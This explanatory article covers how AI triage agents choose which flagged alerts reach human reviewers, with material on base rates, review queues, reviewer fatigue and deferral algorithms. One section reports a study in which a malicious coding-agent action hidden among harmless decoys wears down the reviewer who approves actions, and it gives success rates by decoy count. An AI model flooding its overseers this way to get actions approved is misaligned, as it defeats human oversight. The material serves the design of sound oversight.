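# How AI Agents Should Triage Flagged Cases When People Cannot Review Them All

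## What triage decides when cases outnumber reviewers

Triage sorts flagged cases into those that a person will examine and those that nobody will. Banks, security teams, online platforms and hospitals run software that monitors events, such as payments, logins, posts or scans, and flags the ones that may be harmful. Security and banking staff call each flagged case an alert. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and there are usually far more than staff can examine. Some organisations now give the first look to a triage agent, a system built on a large language model that can query databases, read the results and issue a verdict. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that such agents halve the time it needs to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

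### From detector to decision

The process begins with a detector. In computer security this is often a rule, a query that software runs against every new record in a log. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026), a study of a large public collection of such rules, reproduces one that fires when a Windows computer runs the certificate tool certutil with the option "encode". An intruder can use that option to disguise data before smuggling it out, but people also encode files for ordinary reasons, and the rule's notes warn that legitimate use will set it off. The log record often contains nothing that would tell the two apart, so the rule's maintainer cannot simply write a more precise rule. The maintainer can instead add an exclusion, a form of suppression that stops the rule from raising a case in the stated circumstances, so there is nothing to triage.

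When the rule fires, a person or a program has to settle the case. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches an organisation's networks. A first tier of staff or software either closes each alert or escalates it for deeper investigation. Escalating a harmless alert only wastes an analyst's time, but closing a real one may let an attack proceed, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

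Banks can choose a middle course between dismissing an alert and investigating it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on anti-money-laundering (AML) work, sets out three possible rulings: the alert has an innocent explanation, the bank should keep monitoring, or the alert should become a case for investigation and perhaps a report to the authorities. If an agent rather than an analyst makes either of the first two rulings, no person has seen the alert. For counting, the useful distinction is therefore between escalating a case, which means sending it to a human reviewer, and closing it automatically, which means ending it without a person seeing it. A real case is a flagged case that is in fact harmful and should reach a person.

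### Alert volumes and base rates

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), counted 115.6 million network alerts at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois. The SOC averaged about 134,000 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. Dhananjeyan and U cite these two averages as a range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. In the later period, a router handled 45% of the alerts automatically, mainly by blocking the addresses behind them. That left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each if all nine worked every day of the week.

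The researchers then sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause. Only 1,114, about 0.01%, came from true attacks, meaning attacks that compromised a system or did damage. Another 27% recorded failed attempts, most of them scans in which outsiders probed the network for a way in. At least 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched the behaviour it was written to detect but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. Outside firms testing the SOC's defences by arrangement set off 2.7 million of these, and messages about logging failures accounted for another 2.6 million. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%.

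A detector can produce a flood of harmless alerts without being faulty, because legitimate activity can match what it is built to detect. These matches are called benign triggers. *99% False Positives*, a qualitative study of 21 practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, found that staff attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. For example, a hired tester and a burglar may try the same door, and the detector lacks the context that distinguishes them, such as a contract or a work schedule.

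The 0.01% base rate, the share of flagged cases that are real, counts alerts rather than incidents. A single intrusion, through a misconfigured database server in November 2021, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. An agent that escalated one of those 1,101 alerts would have brought the intrusion to an analyst's attention, but counted by alert, it would have caught less than 0.1% of them. Anyone measuring triage therefore has to say whether they are counting alerts or incidents. The unclassified alerts may also include attacks that the SOC missed. Triage cannot recover cases that no detector flagged. Of eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four were discovered through account owners, administrators or other tools, with no useful network alert.

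Banks face similar odds. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied eleven banks for a 2020 report on the Bank Secrecy Act. One community bank had reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine suspicious activity reports, the notices that US banks send to the government when they suspect a crime. It therefore reported about 0.1% of its alerts. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 much larger banks, found a higher share. Those banks employed over 14,000 people on compliance, reviewed roughly 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports, or about 4%. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The base rate in banking depends on whether a "real" case is one worth reporting or one that leads to an inquiry from law enforcement, and a bank has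 to choose a definition before it can measure the rate.

The reports also form a queue for whoever receives them. US financial institutions filed 4.7 million of them in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal.

A content platform's classifier flags posts for moderators, and a hospital's imaging software flags scans for radiologists. Moderators and radiologists can review only so many a day, so somebody must decide which flagged items can wait or go without human review.

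### What an agent adds to a fixed score

The older way to choose which cases people review is to score them. Software computes a number from a fixed list of facts about each case and sends those above a threshold to people. Tsegai and colleagues note that more elaborate systems, which link related events or trace cause and effect through the logs, are limited in the same way as the simple score, because a procedure fixed in advance determines which context they consider. When the evidence is too thin to settle a case, these systems do not look for more.

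An agent can investigate an alert, using the answer to one query to choose the next. For the certutil alert, it might check whether the account belongs to an administrator, whether the same command runs every night, and whether the encoded file left the network afterwards.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a workflow that limits how a language model investigates an alert. The model receives the alert and an overview of the surrounding log, including the number of events and the most common signatures and addresses. It picks up to four prepared database queries, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third uses only that summary to return one of four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. The last verdict sends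 the case back to the start, but the loop can run only twice. Models were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it. The test used only an invented alert that read "Suspicious behaviour" and two half-hour stretches of logs from a single web server.

A broader comparison suggests that letting an agent gather evidence helps rather little on its own. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested three set-ups on security investigations from working SOCs. They scored each by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system catches most of the real cases and escalates few harmless ones.

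| Set-up | F1 on cases needing action | Tool calls per alert | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.61 | 0 | 28 seconds |
| One model with tools | 0.66 | 1.3 | 45 seconds |
| Several agents with separate roles and the same tools | 0.78 | 3.1 | 152 seconds |

The larger gain came with separate agents for choosing the line of inquiry, fetching the evidence and weighing it. That version also processed nearly six times as much text as the single model with tools, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better evidence and how much from longer deliberation.

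A fixed score treats every case alike, and an engineer can see why a case fell below the cutoff. An agent that is free to decide how to investigate may search thoroughly in one case and barely at all in the next, so its verdict depends partly on what it happened to look for.

### A worked example

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real, each from a separate incident. This 1% base rate is a hundred times that of the Illinois SOC, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The staff can carry out 600 reviews a day if nobody is too tired to do them properly. They use 500 to review alerts the triage agent escalates and the other 100 to check alerts it closed.

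On a typical day the agent escalates 500 alerts, of which 90 are real and 410 harmless. It closes the other 9,500, of which 10 are real and 9,490 harmless. The table compares the agent with two crude alternatives, escalating 500 alerts at random and closing everything. The figures for random escalation are averages.

| Measure | Calculation | Triage agent | 500 at random | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
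| Closure rate | closed ÷ all flagged | 9,500 ÷ 10,000 = 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Detection rate (recall) | real escalated ÷ all real | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Precision | real escalated ÷ all escalated | 90 ÷ 500 = 18% | 1% | undefined |
| Miss rate among closed cases | real closed ÷ all closed | 10 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 0.105% | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all flagged | (90 + 9,490) ÷ 10,000 = 95.8% | 94.1% | 99% |

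Accuracy, the most familiar of these measures, ranks the three almost in reverse order of usefulness. An agent that closes everything is right about all 9,900 harmless alerts and wrong about the 100 real ones, so it scores 99% while detecting nothing. The working agent scores lower because it makes 420 mistakes instead of 100. But 410 of those 420 are unnecessary reviews, for which the SOC has already set time aside, and accuracy counts each one the same as a missed attack. The distortion grows as real cases become rarer. At the Illinois base rate of 0.01%, closing everything would be 99.99% accurate.

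The closure rate is a poor target because it also fails to distinguish good triage from bad. It is 95% whether the agent picks the 500 alerts skillfully or at random, since it measures only how much work the agent has saved people.

Precision of 18% means that more than four in five escalated alerts prove harmless, but it is close to the maximum. There are only 100 real alerts to find, so a perfect agent that filled all 500 places would reach just 20%. The miss rate of 0.105% is less impressive than it looks, because the base rate is so low that closing every alert would give a miss rate of only 1%. With the agent's triage, a closed alert is about nine and a half times less likely to be real than an alert drawn from the whole stream.

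The base rate also governs how far a result carries from one setting to another. Write *r* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates. Then

precision = *rd* ÷ (*rd* + *f*(1 − *r*))

In the example, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 410 ÷ 9,900, or about 4.1%, which gives a precision of 18% when *r* is 1%. The test set that Tsegai and colleagues built contains 225 attack alerts out of 1,247, a base rate of 18%, and the same *d* and *f* would give a precision of about 83% on it. At the Illinois rate of 0.01%, they would give about 0.2%, or one real alert in every 460 or so that reached an analyst. A buyer cannot use the precision from a vendor's trial to predict the precision on their own cases without knowing how common real cases are in both.

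This arithmetic assumes that the truth about all 10,000 alerts is known, but reviewers in a working SOC learn it only for the 500 alerts they open. That is enough to calculate precision, and the closure rate can be calculated without any review. The detection rate, miss rate and accuracy all depend on the 10 real alerts that the agent closed and recorded as harmless. The staff's only routine chance of finding those 10 is in the 100 reviews they reserve for closed alerts.

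## Working out how many cases people can review well

The worked example assumes the SOC can review 600 alerts a day. A manager might estimate this from the number of analysts and their speed. If ten analysts cover the day in eight-hour shifts and each takes six minutes over a typical alert, they could review 800 alerts a day. Breaks, handovers and the occasional alert that takes an hour reduce that to about 60 per analyst, or 600 in all. The agent should escalate fewer than 600, because alerts arrive unevenly and people may make worse decisions when they are rushed or tired.

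### Why a review queue needs slack

An agent that escalates 500 alerts on an average day may send several in one minute and none for the next ten. Alerts then have to wait, even though the team has time to spare over the day as a whole. The simplest model of a queue assumes random arrivals, review times that vary randomly around an average, and a single reviewer who takes cases in turn. If the reviewer can finish *μ* cases a day and *λ* arrive, then on average

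time from arrival to verdict = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*) days

cases waiting or under review = *λ* ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

The table treats the whole team as one reviewer who can finish 600 alerts in 24 hours. Its last column shows how long the team would need to finish 300 extra alerts using only its spare capacity.

| Escalations a day | Capacity used | Average time to verdict | Average alerts in hand | Time to clear 300 extra |
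|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83% | 14 minutes | 5 | 3 days |
| 570 | 95% | 48 minutes | 19 | 10 days |
| 594 | 99% | 4 hours | 99 | 50 days |
| 600 or more | 100% or more | no stable value | no stable value | no limit |

If a team can review 600 escalations a day, going from 500 to 594 adds less than a fifth to its work but makes the average escalation take about 17 times as long. The delay depends on the gap between arrivals and capacity, which shrinks from 100 to 6. At 600 there is no gap, so the team can never make up the time it loses in quiet spells. Above 600, the backlog grows each day by the number of escalations over capacity.

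Real queues are worse than this model predicts because alerts come in bursts. At the Illinois SOC, a single intrusion set off 1,101 alerts. A team with 100 spare reviews a day would need eleven days to clear them if it reviewed each alert separately. It makes sense to group alerts from the same incident before estimating the workload.

The SOC's analysts do 100 audit reviews a day, in which they check alerts that the agent closed. These reviews can wait until the afternoon or the next day, whereas an escalated alert may be an attack in progress. Analysts can therefore do audit reviews when few escalations are coming in, and stay busy almost all the time without much delaying urgent work. In a busy month, though, escalations can take up the time meant for audit reviews. If escalations rise to 570 a day, analysts have time for only 30 audit reviews, and nobody complains, because escalated alerts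 still get a verdict within an hour on average.

A weekly minimum protects the audit better than a daily one. If escalations arrive at random and average 3,500 a week, they will stay below 3,600 in about 19 weeks out of 20, leaving room for at least 600 audit reviews. Guaranteeing those 600 every week means capping escalations at about 514 a day. In this example, the audit limits how many cases the agent can escalate well before waiting times do.

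### A model in which more review lets more danger through

The queue formulas assume that an analyst's last review of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The study concerns a guard, a program that decides which actions of a coding agent, such as deleting files or deploying software, need a person's approval. Turan assembled 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard escalated those at or above a threshold. A formula stood in for the human reviewer:

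*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 50% at the 50th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then varied the guard's threshold for escalating actions. The guard let dangerous actions through when it escalated rarely, and the tired reviewer approved them when it escalated often.

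| Reviewer capacity (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed curve. Averaging the formula over 125 reviews with a capacity of 25 gives a miss rate of about 52%, whatever the guard does, which accounts for most of the 57%. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and that reviewers don't recover after a break.

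The result also depends on the order of review. Escalating everything does harm because harmless actions use up the reviewer's best attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could start with the highest-scoring actions, adding low-scoring ones at the end would do no harm in this model, since a 20% chance of catching something is better than none. The case for a ceiling is therefore stronger when people must review cases as they arrive, as when an agent is waiting for permission, than when they work through a sorted backlog.

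An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires in this way. Turan simulated one malicious action hidden behind harmless decoys, again with a capacity of 25. Against a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 decoys gave the attack a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. Against a guard that escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 decoys to have any chance. With 250 decoys, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

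Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a more elaborate curve, in which a simulated expert warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a twentieth of the session and then falls towards 70%. Their system, FALCON, learns whether to assign each case to the AI or the expert, based on the case and how many the expert has already handled. Its operator sets a lower and an upper limit on the expert's share of the cases. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that assume human performance is constant, when the expert handled the same share of cases. This is good evidence that software can adapt to fatigue if fatigue follows such a curve, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

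Reviewers also disagree when they are fresh. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Personas may not represent analysts well, and the reference labels used to score the guard were Turan's own. But disagreement uses up review capacity wherever an organisation settles it with a second opinion. If one alert in ten needs a second reviewer, 600 reviews cover about 545 alerts.

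### What happens to real reviewers

Radiology comes closest to a real test of Turan's curve, because hospitals recheck some scans and find some of the mistakes. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied 643 errors at one US academic hospital. Neuroradiologists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90, or 2.26 times as many (the paper's "226% higher" should be 126%). Errors rose with volume, as in Turan's curve, but much less steeply. The researchers chose the cutoffs that best separated the groups, which tends to exaggerate a difference. But they also suspect that busy shifts contain more simple scans, which would mean the true effect of volume is larger.

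A much larger data set provides less evidence that fatigue causes errors than it appears to. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations that one company's radiologists read remotely. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, against 68 for all shifts. This difference is not evidence of fatigue, because a shift with more examinations has more chances for error. If every examination carried the same small risk regardless of workload, the variation in shift size in the study would by itself give shifts with an error an average of about 120 examinations. Errors also peaked ten to twelve hours into a shift. That is more suggestive of fatigue, but the number of errors in each hour needs to be compared with the number of examinations read in that hour.

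The main evidence against the curve comes from English breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not fall as they read 200 cases in a row. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The pattern held when a second expert read the same cases in reverse order, so easier cases at the end of the list cannot explain it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a smaller test, also found that people judging pairs of texts did no worse late in a session than early on.

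These findings are compatible if hurrying harms accuracy more than working for a long time does. Ivanovic and colleagues compared busy shifts with quiet ones, and doctors have less time per scan when they have 80 to read than when they have 19. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared early cases with late ones when experts set their own pace. They also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance clearly declined over time only when the workload was high. Radiology Business reports a study of trainee radiologists who had nearly three times the odds of a miss on high-volume shifts and also made more errors in busy moments. The evidence on rest is harder to interpret. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that junior doctors needed no more corrections at night than by day, but they had compulsory rest around night shifts and also read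 fewer scans an hour at night, 20 instead of 26.

The number of alerts a person sees at once may matter more than the day's total. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) followed 112 clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended care. Each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one, and acceptance fell further when reminders about the same patient were repeated. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months. Clinicians may be right to ignore some reminders, so acceptance does not measure accuracy, but the finding is another reason to merge duplicate alerts.

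Reviewers may also relax as they get used to an agent's work, whether or not they are tired. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who checked code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean a growing backlog. Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the agents' code, and if the code improved, approving more of it was reasonable.

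Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are still reviewing well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt sure of their work but missed defects that produced no visible error, having run generic checks instead of looking for evidence specific to the task. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output.

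### Setting a limit and deciding what happens beyond it

Since the best evidence is about pace, a limit should start from the time a proper review takes, which differs by risk tier. Ivanovic and colleagues cite British guidance that allows a radiologist up to six CT or MRI scans an hour but only two complex ones, so a complex scan counts as three simpler ones. A SOC can weight its alerts the same way. An analyst who can review 60 routine alerts a day might instead take 45 routine alerts and five serious ones, each counted as three.

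Each reviewer should also have their own limit. Roberson (2012), a public comment, quotes US rules for people who screen cell samples for cancer. A supervisor must set each screener's maximum based on that person's performance and reassess it at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat that number as a target. Supervisors must also recheck a tenth of the slides that a screener called negative. A security operations center could measure each analyst's accuracy by mixing in alerts whose answers it already knows.

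Compulsory breaks have weaker support. European aviation rules normally require baggage screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images. For mammography, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues instead recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length the expert chooses, because false alarms rose again after each break. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue, and Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. Both proposals are easy to try. Faster reviews alone are not a reliable warning sign, since the mammography experts sped up by a quarter without missing more cancers.

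The SOC can then work out whether exceeding the limit is worthwhile. In the example, the agent passes on 90 of the 100 real alerts when it escalates 500. If analysts recognise 95% of those, they stop 85.5 attacks a day on average. Suppose that escalating 700 would pass on 95 real alerts but force analysts to hurry. If the share they recognise falls below 90%, they stop fewer attacks than they did with 500 escalations, despite doing 200 more reviews.

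Managers should decide beforehand what to do when the limit is passed, because in a surge the easiest response is to review faster. They have three main options:

- **Slow the source.** The SOC can repair a detection rule that has started misfiring, or narrow what its own agents may do if their requests are causing the flood. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing a permitted rate of escalation into an agent's mandate, so that a flood automatically narrows the agent's scope or brings in a second approver. A second approver adds to the work, though, so that option helps only if the person comes from outside the overloaded team. Nor can a SOC slow down its attackers.
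- **Pause low-priority work.** Analysts can put off routine reports and rule maintenance for a few days. The audit reviews should be exempt, since a surge is when the agent is most likely to meet something unfamiliar.
- **Add reviewers.** At 570 escalations a day, plus the 86 audit reviews needed to reach the weekly minimum, the SOC needs 656 places. One more analyst would bring it to 660, but with almost no slack, so a surge that lasts calls for two.

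Switching to a better agent can save more review work than adding an analyst, even when the old and new agents are about equally accurate on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Whether the load can outgrow any team

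Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that concern safety researchers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a mathematical argument that hiring cannot prevent this for long. Review is adequate only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items, *L* the reviewer time each one needs and *C* the reviewer time available. If the load on the left grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually wins. Hiring only delays the moment. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years. The team in the example, which can do 600 reviews and receives 500 escalations, would be full in about eight months even if it gave up its audit.

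The argument depends on its assumptions about growth, and Naito has not fitted the model to data. It fails if capacity grows as fast as the load in percentage terms. Naito also limits it to settings such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can easily submit more work, and excludes hospitals whose volume of work is set by their own caseload. Security alerts fall in between, because attackers can generate as many as they like but the SOC chooses its detectors. Alert volume can also fall, as it did at the Illinois SOC, where the daily average dropped by about four-fifths from one period to the next.

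Where the load grows steadily, a triage agent postpones the problem for much longer than hiring does. The agent in the example permanently cuts the work by 95%, which by Naito's formula postpones the problem by 11.4 years at 30% annual growth. But its escalations would also grow by 30% a year. To hold them at 500 a day, the agent would have to close a rising share of alerts, reaching 97.7% after three years instead of 95%. If 1% of alerts continued to be real, there would be more than 500 real ones a day after a little over six years, too many for the available places even if the agent never made a mistake.

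## Choosing which cases go to people

In the worked example, the triage agent has 500 review slots a day for 10,000 alerts, so it needs a rule for choosing which alerts go to analysts. The simplest rule compares one number for each alert with a fixed threshold. More complete rules also account for how much harm a missed case would do, how long a review takes, which analyst is free and how many cases are already waiting.

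### From a score threshold to the value of a minute

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed threshold used at Pinterest. Simple filters settle the easy items. A model that reads images and text then scores the doubtful ones for low quality, passes those that score below the threshold and sends the rest to reviewers. This raised the share of doubtful items that pass without review from 20%, under the previous system, to 42%. An estimated 13% of the low-quality items among the doubtful ones were wrongly passed, slightly fewer than before.

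A fixed threshold applies the same standard every day, but the workload varies. A threshold that escalates 5% of alerts gives the SOC 500 reviews on a normal day but 750 on a day with 15,000 alerts, which is more than its analysts can do. The SOC could instead rank alerts by their probability of being real and review the top 500. This keeps the workload constant, but the agent may close an alert on a busy Monday that it would have escalated on a quiet Sunday. Regulators may object to a threshold that depends on staffing. US authorities penalised U.S. Bank, for example, for capping its alerts to suit the number of staff it had. The SOC also can't know the day's top 500 until the day is over, so in practice it would raise or lower the threshold as alerts came in.

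Neither rule accounts for what is at stake. Suppose a bank has flagged two payments. Case A has a 2% chance of being a $50,000 fraud and would take an analyst an hour to check. Case B has a 30% chance of being a $1,000 fraud and would take ten minutes.

| Measure | Case A | Case B | Which goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud | 2% | 30% | B |
| Expected loss (probability × loss) | $1,000 | $300 | A |
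| Expected loss averted per minute of review | $16.67 | $30 | B |

The order reverses twice. Expected loss puts A first because so much money is at risk, but A also takes six times as long. In one hour an analyst could review six cases like B and avert $1,800 of expected loss, or review A and avert $1,000. When time is the scarce resource, the bank should rank cases by

value per minute = probability that the case is real × loss if missed × share of the loss that review would prevent ÷ minutes of review

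The table assumes that review would prevent the whole loss in both cases. If half the money in case B has already gone, reviewing B is worth only $15 a minute, so A goes first.

Ranking by value per minute works well when there are many cases and each takes a small part of the day, but it can fail near the end of a shift. With one hour left and only these two cases to review, starting with B prevents $300 in losses and leaves too little time for A, while starting with A prevents $1,000. The most a team can lose is the value of the first case that does not fit, which matters little over a day of 600 reviews.

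The ranking also shows how much a reviewer's time is worth. If the analysts work down the list and run out of time at cases worth $20 a minute, the bank closes case A without review, despite its expected loss of $1,000. Another hour of review would avert about $1,200 in losses, which a manager can compare with an analyst's hourly wage.

These calculations require the agent's probabilities to be roughly accurate, while picking the top 500 alerts by probability only requires the agent to put them in the right order. If the true chance of fraud in case A is 4% instead of 2%, the case is worth $33 a minute and ranks above B.

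### Assigning cases to analysts with different skills

The value of a review also depends on who does it. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a system called DeCCaF, which they developed largely at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second estimates, for each analyst, the probability that this person would judge the case correctly. A solver then takes a whole batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, and chooses the assignment that maximises the sum

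Σ P(the decision on case *i* is correct, if *a* decides it)

where *a* is either an analyst or the software. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst receives no more cases than their limit for that batch. To allow for the fact that a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, Alves and colleagues give costlier cases more weight when they train the two models.

Optimizing assignments across the whole batch matters when one analyst is better than the rest at everything, because a rule that assigned each case separately would send that analyst every case. Suppose that Ana judges 95% of both routine and difficult alerts correctly, while Ben judges 90% of routine alerts and 60% of difficult ones correctly. If there is one alert of each kind and each analyst can take only one, giving Ana the difficult alert yields 1.85 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.55 if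 she gets the routine one.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts from a public data set of one million bank account applications, which software had generated from real ones. Of these applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. They had no record of real analysts' decisions, so they simulated teams of nine analysts whose errors depended on the details of each application. They ran six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three weights for a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an earlier assignment method in five scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive.

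In that sixth scenario, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty and there were the fewest alerts, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. Its estimates of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than chance. An organisation should therefore check that it can predict its analysts' errors before it assigns work on that basis. The experiment also provides little evidence about automatic closure, because the software decided only about a tenth of the alerts, whereas the agent in the worked example closes 95%.

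The training data were better than most organisations could expect, because the simulated analysts had reviewed randomly assigned alerts and the truth about every application was known. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop whose analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because they were difficult for the software. Data from those purchases are of little use for predicting how analysts would handle the other 95%.

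Assigning cases by skill also creates a problem for the analysts. If Ana gets the hardest alerts, her error rate rises and she may look worse than Ben at her annual review. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts fairly and the software can detect changes in their skills.

### Letting the queue set the bar

DeCCaF needs a batch of cases to sort, but on a platform where posts arrive every second, software has to decide on each one without knowing what will come next. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

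Platforms commonly use two thresholds. The software removes posts whose estimated harm is above the upper one, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. A post that is almost certainly harmful needs no review if software can remove it, so the value of a review depends on how likely the software is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do. Lykouris and Weng measure this with *r*, the smaller of the expected harm of keeping the post and the expected harm of removing it. If misjudging a post does 1 unit of harm per unit of time, whether the post is harmful or harmless, a post with a 50% chance of being harmful has an *r* of 0.5. A post with a 95% chance has an *r* of 0.05, because removing it would be wrong 5% of the time.

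Each post also has a lifetime *ℓ*, the period during which people look at it. A review after that changes nothing. Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, sends a post to reviewers if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and *β* sets how much a wait counts against a review. With a single type of post and a lifetime of 100 periods, they would set *β* to 0.1. A post with an *r* of 0.5 then scores 5, so it joins the queue if five or fewer posts are waiting. If *r* were 0.05, it would join only an empty queue. The bar rises in busy periods and falls in quiet ones without anyone having to forecast the workload.

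Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with sending nothing to reviewers and with sending everything. In their example, one post arrives in every period and the reviewers need two periods on average to finish one. If every post joins the queue, the queue grows until posts reach the front only after their lifetimes have ended. The reviewers are then always busy but prevent no harm. Lykouris and Weng prove that the avoidable loss from either extreme can grow in proportion to the lifetime of posts. Under BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts lived 100 times as long, the bound would rise only tenfold. No fixed rule in a broad class can improve on that rate in every case.

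This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't predict how much a particular platform would save. It also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that a post does equal harm in every period of its life. Gao and colleagues report that people on Pinterest engage with new items mostly at the start, in which case a delay would do more harm than the formula assumes.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put the price of a place in the queue directly into the decision. Their method, KL-PBD, is for a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. It passes the question on when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of adding to the queue:

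*L*(*j*) > *M*(*b*), where *L*(*j*) = *c* × (1 − *h*(*j*))

Here *j* is the model's level of confidence, *h*(*j*) is how often it is right at that level, *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and *b* is the number of questions already waiting. The marginal cost *M*(*b*) is the expert's fee plus the delay that one more question adds for later questions. KL-PBD calculates this delay by working backwards from the end of the planning period, so *M* also depends on how much time is left.

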